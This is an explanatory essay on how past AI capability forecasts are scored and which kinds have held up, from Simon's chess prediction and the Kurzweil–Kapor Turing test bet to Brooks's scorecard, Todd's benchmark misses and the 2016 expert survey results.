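# Which kinds of AI capability forecasts have failed and which have held up

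## How old AI forecasts are sorted and scored

People have forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) would do since before the field had its name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He expected machines to pass 30% of the time by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traced many later forecasts to their sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. Researchers, company heads, journalists and critics have kept making such forecasts, and enough of the dates have now passed to compare which kinds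 did well and which did badly.

Scoring old AI forecasts is difficult mostly because someone must decide which statements to include, and what each one committed its author to, before counting hits and misses.

### From a loose statement to a checkable one

For scoring purposes, a forecast is a statement that something will or will not happen by some date, definite enough to check later. A complete forecast includes an event, a date, a probability, and a resolution rule for deciding whether the event happened.

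Many old forecasts are specific about little more than the date. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That description might or might not include a chess program, or a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else. Another 1964 forecast was that a central store of information with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means access for thousands of people, millions or billions.

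Simon's chess forecast is much better because it has a clear event and date, but it gives no probability. Good gave a rough probability and defined his machine as one that could far surpass any human in all intellectual activities, but he didn't say who would decide whether a machine had met that definition. Without probabilities, a forecaster's record is hard to judge. Having half of one's statements come true is a poor record for someone who was 90% sure of each, but a good one for someone who was 50% sure. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues note in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* that forecasting research is in effect limited to clear events with numerical probabilities. They propose inferring a probability from the forecaster's wording, a method that Open Philanthropy wanted to see tested further before relying on it.

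A bet from 2002 is a good model of a resolution rule. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each question one computer and three humans in separate two-hour text interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans. A committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground settles the details.

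All this detail turned out to be needed. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed what its promoters called a Turing test, but Kurzweil did not claim the money because, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) explains, it was a different test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants conversed with a human and a machine at once for five minutes, and they picked GPT-4.5, prompted to act like a person, as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is far short of the bet's two hours, so a computer can pass this version of the test while the bet stays open. The forecasting site Metaculus also has a question based on the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and forecasters there have together put the chance of a pass at 85%.

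Few old forecasts came with terms like these, so whoever scores them has to supply the missing parts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a time for human-level AI, roughly a machine that matches people across most tasks. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster mentioned only superintelligence, or something a little below human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, describes a more basic problem, that forecasters often had different events in mind. When asked about human-level AI, one researcher thought of a machine that processes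 information on the same principles as a person, and another thought of machines able to do about 80% of human jobs.

Scorers also disagree about the same forecasts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had volunteers assess forecasts from one of Kurzweil's books. The forecasts did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate. Some famous forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article to doubt its reporting. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still lists the quotation as a failed forecast by Minsky.

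### Five ways to sort forecasts

The first way to sort forecasts is by target. A forecast may concern a specific task, such as winning at chess, or a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. It may also concern general ability, such as human-level AI, deployment, meaning regular use by customers, or a social effect, such as lost jobs. A system can often meet one of these targets without meeting another. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) reported a bet on whether passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. Craig Mundie of Microsoft said yes and Eric Schmidt of Google said no, but they disagreed only about deployment, since both accepted that aircraft could already take off, fly and land by themselves.

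Sorting by forecaster separates AI researchers, company leaders, journalists and superforecasters, whom researchers select for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Sorting by method separates trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series at its past rate, from judgement forecasts, which rely on a person's overall impression without an explicit model. Armstrong and Sotala's longer list of methods also includes philosophical argument, a common basis for claims that machines cannot do something. Sorting by direction separates forecasts of "soon", "never" and the milder "not by that date". Lead time is the time between a forecast and its target date.

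Every forecast has a place in all five schemes at once:

| Forecast | Target | Forecaster | Method | Direction | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | Specific task | AI researcher | Judgement | Will happen | 10 years |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | General ability | Mathematician | Judgement | Will happen | 35 years |
| Kapor, 2002: no Turing test pass by 2029 | General ability | Software entrepreneur | Argument from human experience | Not by that date | 27 years |
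| Mundie, 2002: routine pilotless flights by 2030 | Deployment | Company technologist | Growth of computing power, plus judgement | Will happen | 28 years |

### The Brier score and calibration

Where a forecaster has given probabilities, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and Σ means summing over all N forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

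Take an invented forecaster who gives 0.9 to one event, 0.5 to a second and 0.1 to a third. The first happens, the second does not, and the third does. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the score is (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.36. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, someone who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25. Our forecaster therefore did worse than a person who claimed to know nothing, and about three quarters of the damage came from one confident miss. (The original 1950 version of the formula also counts the gap for the event not happening, which doubles the result for yes-or-no questions. On that scale the same forecasts score about 0.71, so it is worth checking the scale before comparing published numbers.)

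A low score may also mean the questions were easy. Anyone can do well by forecasting that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. To account for this, evaluators can score a simple baseline, such as a straight-line projection, on the same questions, but Open Philanthropy found that this is seldom possible with old long-range forecasts.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts on politics and economics over two decades. His main result, which he gives in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, was that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Good calibration does not require much insight, since anyone who says 50% for each toss of a fair coin has it. Measuring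 it requires many forecasts with stated probabilities. Most early AI forecasters left one or two remarks and no probabilities, so nobody can say whether Simon was well calibrated. This is partly why a 2016 survey of AI researchers and a 2022 forecasting tournament are so important in the later record.

### Wrong about the date, or wrong about what is possible

The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon was right that a machine could do it but badly wrong about the speed of progress. His forecast was too soon because its date passed before the event happened. A forecast is too late if the event happens before its date.

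A Brier score does not distinguish a near miss from a wide one. If Simon had given a 0.9 probability to a computer becoming chess champion by 1967, he would have scored 0.81 whether the machine won in 1968, in 1997 or never. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study that tried to allow for near misses by reading every old forecast as "this will first happen in about year Y", but this produced odd verdicts in many cases. One working machine can refute a forecast that something will never happen, but no number of missed deadlines can prove it. A missed deadline therefore supports a sceptic who said "not that soon" much more than one who said "not ever".

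### Which forecasts enter the record

The public record of AI forecasts is not a fair sample because it over-represents early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons for this. People tend to publish opinions that will surprise their readers, and those who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to write about it than those who expect it in a century. The people who collect forecasts also introduce bias. One database recorded the Turing test bet as a forecast by Kurzweil but left out Kapor, who had committed just as firmly to the other side. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts very roughly estimates the combined effect at less than a decade. Who enters the field also biases the record. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that researchers working directly on general AI expect it roughly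 two decades earlier than other AI researchers do, and they make a large share of the recorded forecasts.

A 1972 survey suggests that the famous quotations leave out many more cautious views. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser suspects that early AI scientists who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write their doubts down. Surveys reduce this problem because they also collect the views of people who have nothing striking to say. Large recent surveys also check whether the people who reply differ from those who do not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports one such survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023.

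Writers also select old forecasts to suit their arguments. Open Philanthropy observes that those who believe in long-range forecasting list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list embarrassing ones. Two recent collections show how the choice of entries can determine the result. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has only two categories, "falsified" and "open", so it cannot record a forecast as correct. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does record correct forecasts, which made up one in five settled forecasts as of September 2026, but its editors log "the loudest public predictions", so that rate is weak evidence about other forecasts.

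### Dates that have not come

The most serious distortion affects forecasts of human-level AI. Until people agree that such a machine exists, every forecast whose date has passed counts as a failure and forecasts with later dates can't be scored, so the success rate is zero however skilled the forecasters were. When Armstrong and Sotala found 15 failures among 95 forecasts in 2012, none of the 95 could have counted as a success.

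Scoring only the forecasts that have come due can give a misleading picture. Suppose ten people in 1970 each name a different year for human-level AI: 1980, 1990 and so on up to 2070. Suppose also that it arrives in 2031. Someone who tallies the results in 2026 finds that all five forecasts due by then have failed, and concludes that such forecasts are worthless. The tally leaves out the person who named 2030 and was off by one year. Anyone who forecast "not by 2000" or "not by 2020" has a perfect record, but this took no skill beyond choosing that side, because every "not by" forecast that comes due before human-level AI arrives is correct.

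Surprising successes are selected in the opposite way. A writer who starts from an achievement that made headlines because few people expected it, then looks up earlier forecasts, will find that most gave too late a date. The few people who predicted it correctly look brilliant but often are not. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, and finds support for this in two laboratory experiments and in economists' published forecasts. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict rare events, so those who do are mostly people who overreact.

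A forecaster can correctly predict a rare success and still have a poor Brier score, on which lower is better. If one of 100 new companies will be a huge success, a cautious forecaster might give each of them a 2% chance, while a bold one might give 90% to twenty of them, including the winner, and 2% to the rest. The bold forecaster can claim to have predicted the success, but his score is 0.15, against 0.01 for the cautious one. Tetlock describes the same pattern among his experts in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Those who saw everything through one big idea made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, but did clearly worse on average.

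### Classes that overlap

Even with a clean sample, comparing two classes of forecast can mislead, because the five ways of sorting are not independent. Forecasts of general ability tend to have long lead times and rest on judgement, while forecasts of benchmark scores tend to have short lead times and extend a measured trend. If the benchmark forecasts do better, the cause could be the target, the method or the lead time. Forecasts also cluster by source. About 70% of the individual forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Question wording matters too. AI Impacts reports modest evidence that people give later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it reaches a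 certain probability, so a gap between two surveys may come from their wording.

The effect of one feature can be isolated by holding the others constant, for instance by asking two groups about the same events and dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), on the related problem of testing AI systems that make forecasts, describes the gold standard as asking about unresolved questions, waiting for them to resolve, and then scoring the answers. A small part of the AI record meets this standard. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had resolved by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). The older record contains only the evidence that people happened to leave. Simon's forecast about chess and Good's about an ultraintelligent machine have different targets,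 and their lead times differ by 25 years, so even careful scoring cannot separate the effect of target from that of lead time.

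## Five readings of the record

Writers who know this record well draw different lessons from it. Some think the dates in AI forecasts are nearly always too early, while others think those in recent forecasts have mostly been too late. Some trust forecasts of measured technical trends and little else. Others argue that even a correct forecast of what AI can do is little help in predicting its effect on the economy. The most cautious writers doubt that the record can show which kinds of forecast do best.

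### AI forecasts run too soon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again (Brooks 2017). He still expects the technology to have an effect, and starts from the futurist Roy Amara's rule that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His example is GPS. The United States launched the first satellites in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and generally accepted its military value only in the early 2000s. GPS now also helps synchronise the US electrical grid, a use its designers never considered.

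Brooks blames many of the early overestimates on observers judging AI programs as they would judge people. A person who can tell you that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. Observers who assumed the same of the image-labelling programs of 2017 greatly overestimated them, because the programs could produce the caption but answer neither question. Current models can answer both, so this particular gap closed within nine years. Words such as "learn" and "play" add to the confusion, because each covers many abilities in a person and perhaps only one in a machine.

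The scientist and author Gary Marcus adds that demonstrations often mislead. In *An epidemic of AI misinformation* (The Gradient, 2019), he described a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to handle a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out the moves, but many people who saw the video thought the system had learned to solve the puzzle. The cube also contained Bluetooth sensors, and the hand succeeded with at most 20% of fully scrambled cubes.

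Both men also distrust exponential curves. Brooks once relied on one himself when he was raising research money. He showed sponsors that the storage on a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. The same rate would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone of that year had 256. Growth stopped because customers could already carry all their music. Brooks says an exponential can also end at a physical limit, or may never have been a real exponential, and he puts AI in this last group. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, took thirty years to succeed, and he sees no physical process that would make such successes arrive on schedule. In Fortune (2025), Marcus made a similar point about scaling laws, which describe how a model's measured accuracy at predicting words changes with its size and training. He called them observations that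 might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably has.

Marcus also thinks that bold forecasts benefit the people who make them, bringing researchers publicity and funding and company leaders a higher share price. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Musk's statements. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus regards the second as the same forecast with a later date, and he offered to bet a million dollars against each.

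On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions have held up well but were overall a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

Brooks's scorecard is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of its entries take the form "no earlier than". One says that robots able to carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door will not be in use before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks marks this correct well ahead of time because nobody has given a plausible demonstration, but it would be equally correct if the robots arrived in 2028 or in 2060. He took a bigger risk in predicting that the "next big thing"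 in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would build on work already in print. Large language models fit that description in 2023, though he says he had no idea that they would be the next big thing. Brooks scores his own predictions, as does Marcus, who in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

### Forecasters now run too late

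Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that he and nearly every group had expected slower progress than occurred. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he estimated that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

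Todd gives several reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last or fall back to the older one. He often put his forecast about halfway between the two, but the faster rate lasted. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

He also used the wrong scale to project benchmark scores. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points adds two more every six months and expects 10% after another year and a half. One who thinks in ratios expects the score to double every six months, to 8%, 16% and then 32%. Todd came to think that ratios are the better guide when models have only begun to make progress on a benchmark. Ratios must fail as a guide near the top, because no score can exceed 100%.

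Another mistake was misreading what test scores meant. Todd suspected that AI would find new mathematical problems much harder than difficult problems with known answers. He gave it a 7% chance of solving an open problem of the highest rank by December 2027, but in October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had forecast this kind of progress, and Todd notes that Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

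The idea that people underrate fast growth is much older. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that most forecasts are "far too conservative". Shannon's reason was that people tend to extend the past along a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. But in the same article he said that machines smarter than people were a long way off, so he did not think this general rule was enough to predict when they would arrive.

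Todd's misses do not prove that forecasters have a lasting bias. Someone unsure whether a faster rate will continue has good reason to forecast something between the slower and faster rates, which will be too low if the faster rate continues and too high if it does not. Because most benchmarks rose for the same underlying reasons, forecasters who hedged missed in the same direction on many questions. A long list of late forecasts from 2025 and 2026 may amount to one surprise counted many times. Todd says he had corrected both the hedging and the misreading of scales by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

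### Measured technical trends are predictable, and most other things are not

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's future. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorts the story's claims by subject. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then develop into agents, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run of 2024 was close. He was wrong to expect a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, and he now thinks he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views.

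Nardo thinks forecasters did well because they took log-linear graphs seriously. On such a graph, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line that forecasters can extend with a ruler. Nobody has such a line for how Democrats will come to think about AI risk or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter increasingly to the course of AI, so good forecasters of capability should expect their advantage to shrink.

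Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, have turned this approach into a method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) explains that they filled the scenario with checkable numbers so they could later measure how fast events were moving compared with the story. If progress runs at half the scenario's speed, an event the story places a year after publication should take two years. They then adjust the result for anything likely to change the speed, such as slower growth in the computing power used for training. This partly answers Brooks's worry about exponentials, because the forecaster looks for the causes of a trend and asks when they will weaken. In their first grading, the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

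Nardo's evidence comes from only two scenarios, both involving Kokotajlo, and people probably still discuss the 2021 one because so much of it came true. Extrapolating trends also can't explain all of that scenario's successes. Kokotajlo forecast that chatbots would talk about their feelings while companies shaped what they said, though no graph in 2021 showed a trend toward this. And some things outside the technology do follow measurable trends, such as OpenAI's revenue, which *AI 2027* forecast to within about 10% for 2025. A forecast's success may depend on whether anyone has measured the quantity for several years, whatever its subject.

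### Capability and its spread through the economy are separate

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Each stage has its own maximum speed, and the large economic effects come only with diffusion, which they expect to take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

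A forecaster might correctly predict in 2025 that AI will draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer by 2027. Whether law firms then hire fewer junior lawyers depends on who is liable for mistakes, what clients will accept and how quickly firms change their routines. The forecaster could be an excellent judge of AI and know nothing about these factors.

Brooks reaches a similar view from the history of engineering in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and reshaping the world economy takes over fifty. For example, Bell Labs began work on the Unix operating system in 1969, its free descendant Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. When a reader asked whether such cycles were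 getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the "this time is different" mistake about each of his examples.

Past delays are good evidence that large delays are normal, but that reply is too quick because part of the delay in his hardware examples came from building and replacing machines, and a chatbot runs on phones and computers people already own. Todd reports that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected. He also says that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, large effects on employment and total output had not appeared by October 2026. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

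### The record is too thin to rank kinds of forecast

Luke Muehlhauser asked in his 2016 review for Open Philanthropy whether today's forecasters should correct for a supposed habit of overrating AI. He found less overrating than he had heard about. Excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s seems to have been mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to one narrow job, and some of these made money. The collection of forecasts he studied has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. If he is right, the familiar story of repeated failure to forecast human-level AI is based largely on one group of people in one period.

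Some early failures also look different in context. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but in the same passage he said that people would keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, including some service work. The number of failures depends on how one counts them. A scorer could count Good as one mistaken forecaster or as three failed forecasts. Besides his 1965 forecast, he guessed in 1962 that an explosive advance in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and in 1970 that an ultraintelligent machine would come in about 1994, give or take ten years.

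The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser guesses that, at the time, a few hours with leading researchers could have persuaded him to share their optimism, but that a week or more of serious study would probably have left him closer to the views of Pierce and Shannon.

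He concluded that nobody should draw strong lessons from patterns in such a sample. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, came to a similar view of old long-range forecasts in general. This caution still applies to forecasts made decades ahead, but less so to short-range forecasts, because tournaments and surveys since then have asked many people precise questions at once.

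### Where the readings agree and where they part

Most of these views can be true together because they concern different things. Brooks's scorecard mostly covers robots, vehicles and rockets, while Todd's examples are mostly benchmark scores and revenue, so the first group of forecasts can give dates that are too early while the second gives dates that are too late. Nardo agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that skill at forecasting capability does not carry over to forecasting the economy, but Nardo finds economic change hard to predict, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will be slow. Muehlhauser's doubts about old forecasts are compatible with ranking new ones.

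Marcus and Todd do contradict each other about language models. Marcus predicted that in 2026 many would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. Todd expected four sources of progress, including larger training runs and more computing time per answer, to last through 2028. In October 2026 he found all four still working. The 2026 results in mathematics favour Todd's view.

Seven questions divide these writers, and evidence can help with each of them:

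- Are specific targets easier to forecast than general ability? Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, thought it probably easier to forecast what machines will do than how they will do it. But Todd's worst misses were on very specific targets, so a precise question may only make errors easier to see.
- Who forecasts best? Marcus distrusts company leaders because they profit from optimism, but Todd found that their forecasts for this period were only a little too soon.
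- Do trends beat judgement? Nardo credits straight lines on graphs for the best forecasts of capability, while Brooks's iPod forecast was also a straight line on such a graph.
- What do missed dates show? Marcus takes a missed date as a reason to doubt the same person's next one. It is less clear whether it says anything about how far off the achievement is.
- Is "never" a safer forecast than "soon"? "No earlier than" has served Brooks well, but Marcus's "pure fantasy" lasted little more than a year.
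- What does a demonstration show? Brooks expects a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. In mathematics, Todd found that success on test problems carried over to open ones much sooner than he had expected.
- Does the past record apply now? Brooks thinks the old delays will recur, whereas Todd's forecasts improved once he stopped expecting a return to the older rate of progress.

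## Specific tasks and human-level AI

The belief that general AI forecasts fail while specific ones succeed rests largely on a few early remarks about machines as capable as people. Those remarks were poor forecasts, but some were weaker claims than later readers assume. Researchers surveyed in the same period were far more cautious.

### The famous general forecasts

The oldest forecast is a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which took place in 1956 and gave the field its name. The four organisers, who included Minsky and Shannon, wanted ten people to spend two months on how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues judge the predictions very wrong because nobody had fully achieved any of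 these aims by 2014. That judgement is harsh given the proposal's wording, since the organisers could easily pass if scored on whether there was an advance on one problem, although they fail if scored on their broader ambition.

The organisers were confident because they had spent years turning hard problems into simple models that worked, and because computers already did calculations that had once required very skilled people. Nobody yet knew that parsing an English sentence would be much harder for a machine than those calculations. Armstrong and colleagues also point to an assumption that few people noticed at the time, that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary for thinking. Anyone who expected machines like the IBM 701 to think had to believe this, because the 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. "Forming abstractions"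 takes a great many skills, though it sounds like one, and the organisers could not see how many of them machines lacked.

Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but writers often quote the claim from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all such work by either date.

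In 1970 *Life* attributed to Minsky a forecast with a much shorter deadline, between 1973 and 1978. As quoted, he explained general intelligence with examples such as reading Shakespeare, greasing a car and telling a joke. The examples make the target easier to picture but don't settle what would count as reaching it, since a current chatbot can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes but can't grease a car. Minsky denied making the remark, so it is weak evidence of what he expected.

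In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast of humanlike AI on computer hardware. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations per second, and he expected humanlike performance from a supercomputer by 2010 and from a personal computer by 2030. His hardware forecast held up, since supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but none of them had anything like human intelligence in 2010.

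In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Their median date fell somewhere between 1992 and 2022. Nearly three quarters correctly predicted that such machines would not arrive by 1992, so they avoided their field's well-known error of expecting them too soon, though a forecast that something won't happen by a given date deserves only modest credit. Michie's survey covers perhaps ten times as many people as the known public forecasts from before 1980, but Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count it as a single prediction.

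Over a third of the dated forecasts in that database put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing, and Armstrong and colleagues found the same pattern among the forecasts that had already failed. A forecast of twenty years made in 1970 and the same forecast made in 2000 cannot both have been right. The steady interval suggests that many forecasters picked a date near enough to be interesting but far enough away that they would not soon be proved wrong, instead of estimating how much work remained.

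### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

The best early test of specific forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her AI Impacts *FAQ*. In 2016 she and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and writing a Top 40 pop song. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve the task in less than a year if it chose to.

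Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the median answers with what had happened by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He used the forecasts for five and a half years, because something a lab had just done must have been feasible about a year earlier. He judged that the researchers had expected AI to be able to do about nine of the tasks by then and that it could do ten. Their Brier score was 0.19, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

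He then changed the forecasts to see whether other dates would have done better:

| Forecasts scored | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 0.19 |
| Every lead time divided by 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Every lead time multiplied by 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Every lead time divided or multiplied by 1.5 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| The same forecasts assigned to tasks at random | 0.31 |

The researchers' forecasts were therefore not clearly too early or too late overall. The random version also suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks AI would be able to do first, although Levermore tried only one random assignment.

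The result is less impressive against a tougher comparison. Someone who expected nine successes among the 32 tasks, but knew nothing about individual tasks, could have given each one a chance of about 28%. There were ten successes, so that person would have scored about 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of the individual tasks improved on this score by only about 0.03.

Levermore's rounding probably understates the researchers' skill. Suppose they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Their chance for five and a half years was presumably in between, perhaps 25%, but Levermore recorded 10%. If the task then happened, the squared error was 0.81, where a 25% forecast would have given 0.56. He used the rounded chances for the Brier score, which averages these errors, and for a graph of the researchers' calibration. To get the expected nine successes, he instead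 estimated the in-between chances by eye and added them up.

He also had to decide what counted as success. He counted only public achievements, which probably made his count too low, because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, and a lab may have done it without telling anyone. His own 90% range for the number reached was 7 to 15, and the close match between nine and ten is partly luck. Some errors also cancelled out, since AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

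At least two more of the 32 tasks have become feasible since then: matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and proving theorems good enough for top journals. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and a lab that can do this could also build a system to win the Putnam. Many of the remaining tasks need rulings like those Levermore had to make, such as whether an AI-written song has to enter the Top 40 or only be good enough to.

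### Two dates for nearly the same event

The same surveys also contain general forecasts, which have a problem that waiting for the outcomes won't fix. Grace and colleagues asked about human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is possible when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, they told respondents to consider only what is feasible, not what employers adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

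The researchers nevertheless gave very different dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. But the two dates were more than sixty years apart in every survey.

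This gap also appears in the median individual answers, so a few eccentric respondents did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the 2023 replies. Researchers who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. Those who were asked for the probability within a fixed number of years gave a median of 50% for all tasks within 40 years, but only 10% for all occupations within 50 years.

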